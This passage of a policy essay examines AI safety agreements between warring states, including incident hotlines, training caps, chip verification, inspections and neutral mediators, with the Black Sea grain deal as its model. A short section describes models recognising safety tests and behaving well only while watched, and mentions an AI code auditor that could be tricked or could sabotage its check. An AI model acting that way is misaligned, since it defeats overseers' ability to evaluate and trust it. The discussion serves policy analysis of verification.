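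Each side would gain by avoiding retaliation for something it never ordered. To do so, it would have to admit to the enemy that one of its systems had failed, and probably say which one. An enemy who knows how a system fails can try to make it fail again. In return, the most useful concession would be a promise to delay any response for some hours if the side that gave the warning shut the system down. Each government controls its own forces, so it could keep this promise without relying on a bank or a third country.

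The harder problem is getting an enemy to believe a warning. A government that received an incident warning in wartime would remember false denials like the one Russia gave Turkey after the first strike on Odesa. It would also know that "our AI did it" is a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack. A warning is easier to believe if the sender gives something up, for example by visibly taking a weapon out of service.

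*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a channel that is voluntary, gives neither side an advantage, and covers shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control. Clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state would be handled elsewhere. That rule is sensible in peacetime, but in a war each side would attribute almost any damage to the enemy, so it could exclude the incidents the channel was meant to cover. Jiang's military hotline handles this better because it covers cases where responsibility is still unclear.

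Past hotlines give some reason to doubt that one for AI incidents would work. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A warning delayed that long would be useless if the other side decided within minutes whether to retaliate. An article from China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, also calls an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value".

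The grain deal suggests a partial remedy. Russian and Ukrainian officers at the Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul were in contact every day about ordinary ship movements, so they could raise an unusual one without Moscow or Kyiv first having to decide whether to talk at all. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw a similar lesson from talks between the American and Chinese militaries on safety at sea. Such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical value in them. They advise setting one up before a crisis, advice that would matter even more in a war.

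A government can leave a warning channel easily, by no longer using it, so governments risk little by joining, as with the grain deal. But a country might never learn that its enemy had not reported an incident, whereas Ukraine knew the same day when ships stopped moving.

### A cap on the largest training runs

Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so a cap on their size is meant to delay systems that their makers may be unable to control. The cap would require the largest military sacrifice of the three deals, because a state would forgo models that could be better than its existing ones at finding flaws in enemy networks, analyzing intelligence or designing weapons.

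A cap on training would be a somewhat smaller sacrifice than it looks, because both armies could keep using their existing models and could run more copies of them on the chips freed from training. The cap might therefore increase the use of AI in the fighting while it slowed the arrival of new models. In return for developing new models more slowly, each side would get a similar slowdown from the enemy.

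That exchange could suit two states that were evenly matched in AI. If one was ahead, it would give up the chance to extend its lead, and Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The state that was behind would be agreeing to stay behind, and might lose the war as a result. In the Black Sea, the side that felt stronger refused a truce, but both sides could have reason to refuse a training cap.

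The weaker side would want something in return, most obviously chips. China already argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. The US government controls export licences, so it could deliver more on a promise of chips than the UN could on its promise to help Russia with Western banks. But the US government could not force companies to sell or Chinese buyers to order. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy under licence.

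It would also be strange to offer chips in exchange for a training cap, because they would allow larger training runs as soon as the cap ended. And no government is likely to sell its best chips to a country it is at war with. Sanctions relief on food or medicine would be safer. Russia thought it got little from its memorandum with the UN, so the weaker side would probably want to receive its benefits first.

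A cap is also hard to separate from the war, because the same data centre can be used to train a model, manage hospital records and plan air strikes. Each side would have to show the enemy enough about its data centres to prove that it was keeping to the limit, and that information might serve as a list of targets.

Outside pressure would be weaker too. In 2022, African and Middle Eastern governments could point to food prices that had already risen. Before a serious AI accident, countries pushing for a training cap would be asking two armies to give up an advantage because of a danger that many of their officials doubted. Countries with no large models of their own would still have reason to support a cap, since they could suffer badly if someone else's system escaped control, and both belligerents might want their support.

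### Technical cooperation between enemies

One reason to cooperate even in a war is that some dangers threaten both sides. Bucknall and colleagues list several reasons why rivals have worked together on strategic technology, including risks that neither can manage alone and a wish to avoid unintended escalation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Sharing the designs also served American interests, because Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet bomb without permission.

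The same reasoning can apply to AI. If one country has a reliable way to stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, it may want its enemy to have that method too. A runaway system could damage both countries, and neither could remove that danger by winning battles.

Bucknall and colleagues think some kinds of safety research are unsuitable for cooperation between rivals. They ask whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon involves national secrets. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer, but also makes it more useful. The researchers consider verification methods and shared protocols more suitable, and conclude that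 rivals may be able to cooperate on both.

It defines "coordination" as parties pursuing common goals separately and in parallel, and "collaboration" as doing the work together. Two enemies could coordinate without meeting, by each publishing a safety method or making its own promise. Russia and Ukraine went further under the grain deal, since their inspectors searched ships together. If enemies could do that, they should be able to make parallel promises on AI.

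Sceptics can reply that a technique for keeping AI under control may help the enemy fight, because a targeting system that does what its operators intend is a better weapon. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that safety research can improve capabilities, and that a country in the lead may fear helping its rival catch up. During a war, such help could get soldiers killed, whereas in peacetime the country might only lose some of its lead.

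Wartime secrecy adds to the problem. Some of what Russia learned from the grain inspections was public anyway, but an army would hide the equivalent facts about military AI, such as what a system does and when it fails, from most of its own soldiers.

The recent record of agreements between rivals also favours the sceptics. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Although the United States and Russia were not at war with each other, Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine as one of the key obstacles to extending the treaty, alongside American worries about China's growing arsenal. The Geneva talks on AI lapsed after an American election, with no war involved. Washington shared the permissive action links in peacetime.

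Perry World House answers the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to keep up. It argues that armies take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement reached now would still cover the systems they were only beginning to use. This is plausible for nuclear command, where officials are cautious. It is less convincing for a country at war, which has strong reasons to adopt technology quickly. It also does not help with a training cap, because the model itself could be dangerous before any army adopts it.

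I think the sceptics are right about most joint research once a war has begun. They are less convincing about information that mainly prevents accidents. The United States thought it worthwhile to exchange information on warhead locks with the Soviet Union, even though safer locks also made the Soviet arsenal more reliable. Much also depends on what the two sides do before the war. Neither can take back a safety method it has already published, and officers who already know the other side's incident report format do not have to negotiate one during an attack.

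### What a temporary deal is worth

The grain deal's benefits outlasted the deal. Russia could stop further shipments by leaving in July 2023, but Ukraine kept the money from its earlier exports, and people had already eaten the bread. By contrast, when a year-long cap on AI training ends, both sides can still build the models they put off, and each has had a year to prepare.

Suppose a state plans a training run that would take its chips six months, and a cap holds it up for a year. If the state doubles its stock of chips meanwhile, it can complete the run in three months once the cap ends. It gets the model in month 15 instead of month 6, so the twelve-month cap delays the model by only nine months. If its researchers also halve the computing needed, using smaller runs that the cap allows, the delay shrinks to seven and a half months.

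The state also has no reason to stop at the run it first planned. With twice the chips and methods twice as efficient, a six-month run would amount to four times the original one. Without the cap, developers would have built the smaller model first and could have learned from its faults. Once the cap ends, they may skip it, especially if they think the enemy is doing the same.

Whether a temporary deal is worth having therefore depends on what happens after it as well as during it. Let r₀ be the yearly risk of a disaster with no deal, r₁ the risk while the deal is in force, and r₂ the risk in the period after it ends. If the deal lasts T years and the aftermath D years, the reduction in risk is roughly:

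(r₀ − r₁) × T − (r₂ − r₀) × D

In an invented example, a one-year cap cuts the yearly risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and the race that follows raises it to 5 per cent for a year. The total risk over the two years is the same as it would have been without the cap. If the capped year made the next models safer, so that the risk in the second year was only 4 per cent, the cap would reduce the total by one percentage point.

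The nuclear promise does much better by this measure. While both countries keep it, they avoid the risk of software starting a nuclear war. When it ends, they are back where they would have been without it, unless one of them has secretly prepared an automatic system in the meantime. Incident warnings are similar, because if a warning leads one side to call off a retaliation, closing the hotline later does not undo that. A short deal of either kind would be worth having even if both sides expected it to collapse.

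How much the cap would help depends largely on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from haste and confusion in wartime, a pause until the war ends could avoid much of it, and a longer agreement might be possible afterwards. But if any model above a certain level is dangerous whenever somebody builds it, a delay helps only if people use the time to learn how to control such a model. Governments at war might move their best safety researchers to military work instead.

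A one-year cap would still make sense after a serious incident, when both sides have specific reasons to fear the next training run and a specific fault to fix. It would also make sense if a year is long enough to finish a particular job, such as protecting models against theft or developing a test that both sides trust. The case is stronger if the cap also limits how many new chips each side may install, though that would be harder to agree on because armies want those chips for other purposes.

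An AI agreement would need more careful exit terms than the grain deal did. If either side could end a training cap overnight, as Russia ended the grain deal, a state that had secretly prepared could start a large training run at once, while the other might need three months to get ready. Requiring three months' notice, with the cap still in force, would remove most of that advantage. The cap could also rise in steps, perhaps doubling every few months, so that developers would have to build and test intermediate models before the largest ones.

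Even a well-designed cap would bind only the states that accepted it. Countries outside the grain deal could benefit from the shipments but had little power to disrupt them. With AI, a third country or a company beyond the reach of both governments could keep training larger models. If it was close behind, the two belligerents might give up a military advantage for a year, only for someone else to build the model they feared.

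## How a wartime AI safety deal could be inspected, and who could mediate it

Russian inspectors in Istanbul mainly needed to know whether a ship bound for Ukraine was carrying weapons, and they could find out by looking in its holds. An inspector would learn much less from looking inside a data centre, because the same chips can train a new model one week and run an old one the next.

A cap on AI training would need more inspection than the other AI deals that enemies might make. A promise of human control over nuclear launches would depend mostly on each side's own interest in keeping it, because no army would let its enemy examine its launch software. A warning about a runaway system would need checking only after an incident. An AI counterpart of the JCC would therefore spend most of its time inspecting chips and the buildings that hold them.

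*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state used its declared chips as it said, and that this use followed the rules. They would also have to rule out secret work in declared data centres and find any undeclared ones. A state could cheat by exploiting a gap in any one check, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

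Simpler rules need fewer checks. If the deal limited only how many chips each side owned, inspectors would just have to look for undeclared chips, without checking how the declared ones were used. That would protect military secrets, but armies would resist the limit.

### Counting the chips

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give each state 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The list would give locations, quantities and serial numbers, and states would update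 it every 90 days.

New chips are easier to count than old ones because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms produce nearly all the specialised memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. They could do much of this work outside the United States and China, as the grain inspections took place outside Russia and Ukraine. But China is building its own supply chain, and the war might be fought in or around Taiwan.

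Millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be traced to a company. They think about a million might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. A public catalogue of the largest data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

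Satellites can help find data centres because chips produce heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

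How much a hidden site matters depends on how large a training run the deal allows. Scher and colleagues would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than some 2025 models needed. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. The times below assume the same speed per chip as Scher and colleagues' estimates.

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
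|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

A site too small for satellites to notice could break the lower cap in under two weeks, but breaking the higher one would probably take it longer than the war lasts. A high cap makes inspection much easier but permits more dangerous models. It would also have to come down over time, because better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability each year to about a third of what it was the year before.

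### Visiting the data centres

Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and does not allow continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call it an established and highly effective way to check where chips are. Inspectors compare the serial numbers on a random sample of machines with those in the register.

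The sample need not be large. If a host has replaced 5 per cent of its machines with dummies, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one dummy. If the host has replaced only 1 per cent, the inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance.

Inspectors also have to recognise fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replicas, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the machines work and to check the identity of everyone who shows them around. A government at war could put far more effort into such a deception than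 three people could.

If visits were too dangerous, inspectors could do some checks remotely. A host could carry a camera around the building under their direction, but it could also stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls, and in a war it would help the enemy locate the chip.

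Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send back particular chips at short notice. In a wartime deal, the chips would go to neutral ground, much as ships went to Istanbul. This would show that the host still had the chips, but not what they had been computing.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

The easiest way to enforce a training cap may be to limit how fast chips can exchange data. With 2025 methods, training a large model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Scher and colleagues would therefore let inspectors require slow connections between groups of chips. An army could keep using its existing models, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any military data. This would stop working if developers learned to train large models over slow connections, so the draft would also restrict research on that.

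Electricity use could also help inspectors detect hidden training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current that a chip drew during permitted work and trained a detector to flag anything different. The detector caught nearly all the hidden training, including disguised training. But the experiment used one chip running a small model, and the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work at the start. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips and a hostile owner would be a much harder test.

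Inspectors could also record the data passing in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this at the centre's link to the outside world, without a processor that both sides have to trust. Baker and colleagues consider devices that would also read the traffic between chips inside the building. Both sides would have to take such devices apart to check that nobody had built in a way to spy or cause damage.

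Inspectors could repeat parts of a training run to check that it was what the host claimed. The host would hand over its code, data and intermediate results, and a separate computer would rerun randomly chosen segments to see whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues suggest using a "trusted cluster" for this. The inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, while the host would control what information left the cluster, perhaps allowing only a yes or no. A neutral country could house the cluster, making it the closest equivalent to the anchorage off Istanbul. However, a host might be able to invent records that pass the test, a problem researchers have not fully solved.

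Under the most precise method, each chip would sign a record of what it ran. Some commercial chips have security features that could support this, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a trial of confidential safety tests. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections, and in a wartime deal the attacker would be a state that keeps the chips in its own buildings.

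| Method | Readiness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and serial-number checks | Usable now | What the chips computed |
| Satellites and electricity records | Usable now for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
| Following new chips from the factory | Feasible, but no international system exists | Chips already sold |
| Slow connections between chips | Feasible with 2025 training methods | Training methods that need less data exchange |
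| Current sensors | Research | Whether they work across a whole data centre |
| Rerunning parts of a computation | Research | Invented records |
| Records signed by chips | Parts exist, but not secure against a state | Whether the host has altered the chip |

People can reveal violations that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among the verification methods closest to being ready. War would weaken the first two, because an engineer who told the enemy about a secret data centre could be charged with treason. The warring countries would continue to spy on each other with or without a deal.

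### Models that recognise tests

A deal could instead allow large models as long as they passed safety tests. Both sides could then keep developing them, but inspectors would have to rely on how a model behaved while they were watching, and advanced models are increasingly able to recognise a test.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise a test may try to look harmless during it and behave differently in use. It expects the problem to become harder to detect as models get better at hiding what they have noticed.

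Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor could read secret code and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers AI review of code, but lists the risks that somebody could trick the reviewer or the reviewer could sabotage the check. Each belligerent would also suspect an AI auditor that the other had built.

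For a wartime deal, this favours rules about physical things, such as chips. If a building holds sixty thousand chips, an inspector's absence doesn't change that number.

### Why a data centre is harder to inspect than a ship

A team could search a grain ship in Turkish waters in a few hours, and then the ship left. But a data centre stays in the host's territory, so enemy inspectors would have to enter a country that their own army was attacking. If the host's military uses the data centre's computers to select missile targets, the building might also be a lawful target, and the other side would have a strong military reason to bomb it.

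A register of data centres could therefore also serve as a target list. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, but those two countries were not bombing each other, so the precedent is only partly reassuring. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement, though a general whose country was already under attack would probably see that as a reason to refuse.

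The countries could reduce the danger by declaring only sites with more than about 10,000 H100s. Each side's enemy can probably find most of those by satellite already, so the register would reveal little about their locations. Smaller sites would stay secret, which is tolerable only if the cap is too high for them to exceed quickly.

### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose two states at war agree to a cap of 10²⁷ operations and register their large sites. A neutral state runs the inspection office. Every site gets one visit a month, on a day the neutral state draws by lot.

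1. The neutral state names the site, and the host must open it within 24 hours, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for inspections of suspected sites. The other side's forces hold their fire on that site until the inspectors leave.
2. Three inspectors go in, one from each belligerent and one from the neutral state. Both sides have approved their names in advance, so the host cannot object to them at the gate.
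3. They test a random sample of machines, check the cables and collect the readings from the current sensors. They have 72 hours from the moment they get full access.
4. When the 72 hours end, the site counts as cleared unless an inspector has filed a written finding about particular machines or records.
5. If there is a finding, the host has five days to explain it, and the machines in question stay off. The neutral inspector then decides.

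The whole process takes at most nine days. Under the grain deal, some ships waited more than three months.

Under the grain deal, Russia could hold up Ukraine's exports by withholding approval, so a rule that cleared ships automatically after a deadline would have helped Ukraine. In a data centre inspection, delay helps the host. If the 72 hours began with the announcement, a host could keep the inspectors at the gate for three days and then count as cleared. The 72 hours therefore start only when the inspectors get in, and a host that misses the 24-hour limit for admitting them has to switch off the site's chips until it lets them in.

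The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of a council that must agree unanimously before anyone inspects a suspected site. Either country could block an inspection of its own data centres, much as either side in Istanbul could block a ship. Drawing sites by lot and giving the neutral inspector the final decision in disputes removes that veto.

If inspectors missed a violation, it would have official approval until the next visit, so visits must be frequent enough to give them another chance to catch it. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about four months to reach the cap and would normally face three or four visits in that time. If each visit had a 50% chance of catching the run, the host would get past three visits one time in eight. A site ten times as large would need only 12 days, so a run could start and reach the cap between monthly visits.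 That site would need resident inspectors, like the two that American regulators keep at every commercial nuclear power plant.

| Failure of the grain deal | Rule that would avoid it | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side could be outvoted | The neutral inspector decides disputes | Bribery or threats against one person |
| Nothing set a minimum number of inspections | One visit per site each month | Hosts move forbidden work to sites that have just had a visit |
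| Ships could wait indefinitely | Clearance after 72 hours of full access | Official approval of a violation that inspectors missed |
| Russia shut out a whole port in one dispute | Only the machines in question stay off | A host spreads a violation over many machines |
| Nobody had the job of investigating attacks | The neutral state investigates strikes on registered sites | Its report tells the attacker what survived |

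Because attacks would pause while inspectors were in the building, a host could schedule its most valuable military work for those days, or find reasons to keep the inspectors there. A fixed limit on the length of the pause would help, but it would also put inspectors in danger if they overstayed.

Unclear findings would probably cause more trouble than clear violations. A strange electricity reading might mean secret training or a broken sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to closer investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown. This is sensible, but every shutdown would deprive an army of computing it was using. One side could file doubtful findings just before an offensive, so the neutral inspector would need a way to reject the weakest ones immediately.

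The neutral state also could not enforce its decision. If a host refused to switch off its machines, the other side could only protest, stop complying or leave the deal.

### Who could play Turkey's part

Turkey had access to both presidents, controlled the straits, and traded heavily with Russia. In a war between the United States and China, each of the main candidates to mediate would lack at least one of these advantages.

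| Candidate | Neutrality | Access | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Fairly good, but both belligerents have a veto in the Security Council | Good, with experienced nuclear inspectors | Very little of its own |
| Gulf states | Mixed, with ties to both but a heavy reliance on American security | Good at the level of leaders | Money, energy and sites for data centres |
| Singapore | Fairly good, with close ties to both | Good | Limited, mainly trade and finance |
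| Switzerland | Good by tradition | Good as a host for talks | Very little |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Poor | Good in Washington, much weaker in Beijing | Chips and the machines that make them |

The UN has the most relevant experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which belongs to the UN system, monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with visits, seals and over 1,400 cameras. Its inspectors know how to work in secret facilities whose hosts distrust them. But neither the United States nor China would let the Security Council punish it for breaking the deal, and the Russia-UN memorandum showed that the UN can do little to deliver a promised reward that others control.

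Saudi Arabia hosted the American talks with Russia and Ukraine in March 2025, so at least one Gulf state has recent experience hosting such talks. Gulf governments could also offer the weaker side investment or the use of data centres. But they depend on American licences for their best chips, so China might reasonably doubt that they would rule against the United States.

Singapore and Switzerland would be easier to accept as inspectors, because neither could gain much from cheating. Geneva hosted the 2024 talks on AI, and Singapore hosted the American and North Korean leaders in 2018. Switzerland's adoption of EU sanctions against Russia in 2022 hurt its standing in Moscow and may have made Beijing warier of it too. Neither country could do much to a belligerent that left the deal.

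The countries that supply the chip industry come closest to having the leverage Turkey has from controlling the Black Sea straits. If the Netherlands stopped servicing ASML's machines, or South Korea stopped shipping memory, production of new chips would suffer badly. But this leverage works slowly, since a country can fight for a long time with the chips it already has. It would also mainly affect the United States, because American companies still buy from these suppliers, while export controls have already cut China off from the most advanced products.

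Suppliers could instead offer to resume sales to China. They would need American permission to sell many products, so the reward would again depend on someone outside the mediation.

Taiwan poses a further difficulty because China claims it and a war might be fought over it. Scher and colleagues point to how Taiwan handles nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles and accepts international inspectors through an arrangement with the United States. It could open its chip factories to monitors in a similar way, at least until fighting reached the factories.

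### Whether several states could share the job

Sceptics can say that no state combines neutrality, access and leverage, because the countries with real power over AI supply get it from being part of the American-led chip industry and so are not neutral, while neutral countries have little that either army needs. Turkey's position in 2022 came from its geography, and nobody can arrange an equivalent for AI.

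Supporters of mediation can reply that Turkey had help in 2022 too. The UN negotiated over Russia's exports, Turkey provided the harbour and applied pressure, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue helped design the plan. For AI, Switzerland or Singapore could run the inspection office, with staff trained by the UN's nuclear inspectors. The Netherlands and South Korea could keep the register of new chips and hold back deliveries when the office reported a serious breach.

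Baker and colleagues see a similar trade-off in choosing inspectors. A third party is easier to trust, but takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a great power. They suggest combining national and third-party inspection, for instance by having a national inspection office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A neutral office could also accept satellite pictures and tips from both sides if it checked them itself.

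The reply is convincing for inspection, where the tasks are easy to separate. It is less convincing for applying pressure, since South Korea would be slow to withhold memory chips from its main ally over a suspicious cable found by a Swiss inspector. Sharing the work can also produce competing plans, as it did in the Black Sea in 2026, so one state would have to be responsible for the text.

Mediators may also be able to start a deal without meeting the sceptics' standard, but even one that meets it may be unable to keep the deal going. Turkey had all three qualities and still could not stop Russia from leaving after a year. A group of weaker mediators could probably run a deal that both sides wanted, but it would have even less chance of stopping a side that had changed its mind from leaving.

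Whoever ran the inspections would have to start preparing before the war. The Joint Coordination Centre (JCC) opened five days after the Istanbul signing because searching ships required no new equipment. An AI inspection office would need trained staff, tested sensors and a trusted computing cluster. Baker and colleagues recommend running trial programmes and deliberately trying to defeat the technology before any state relies on it.
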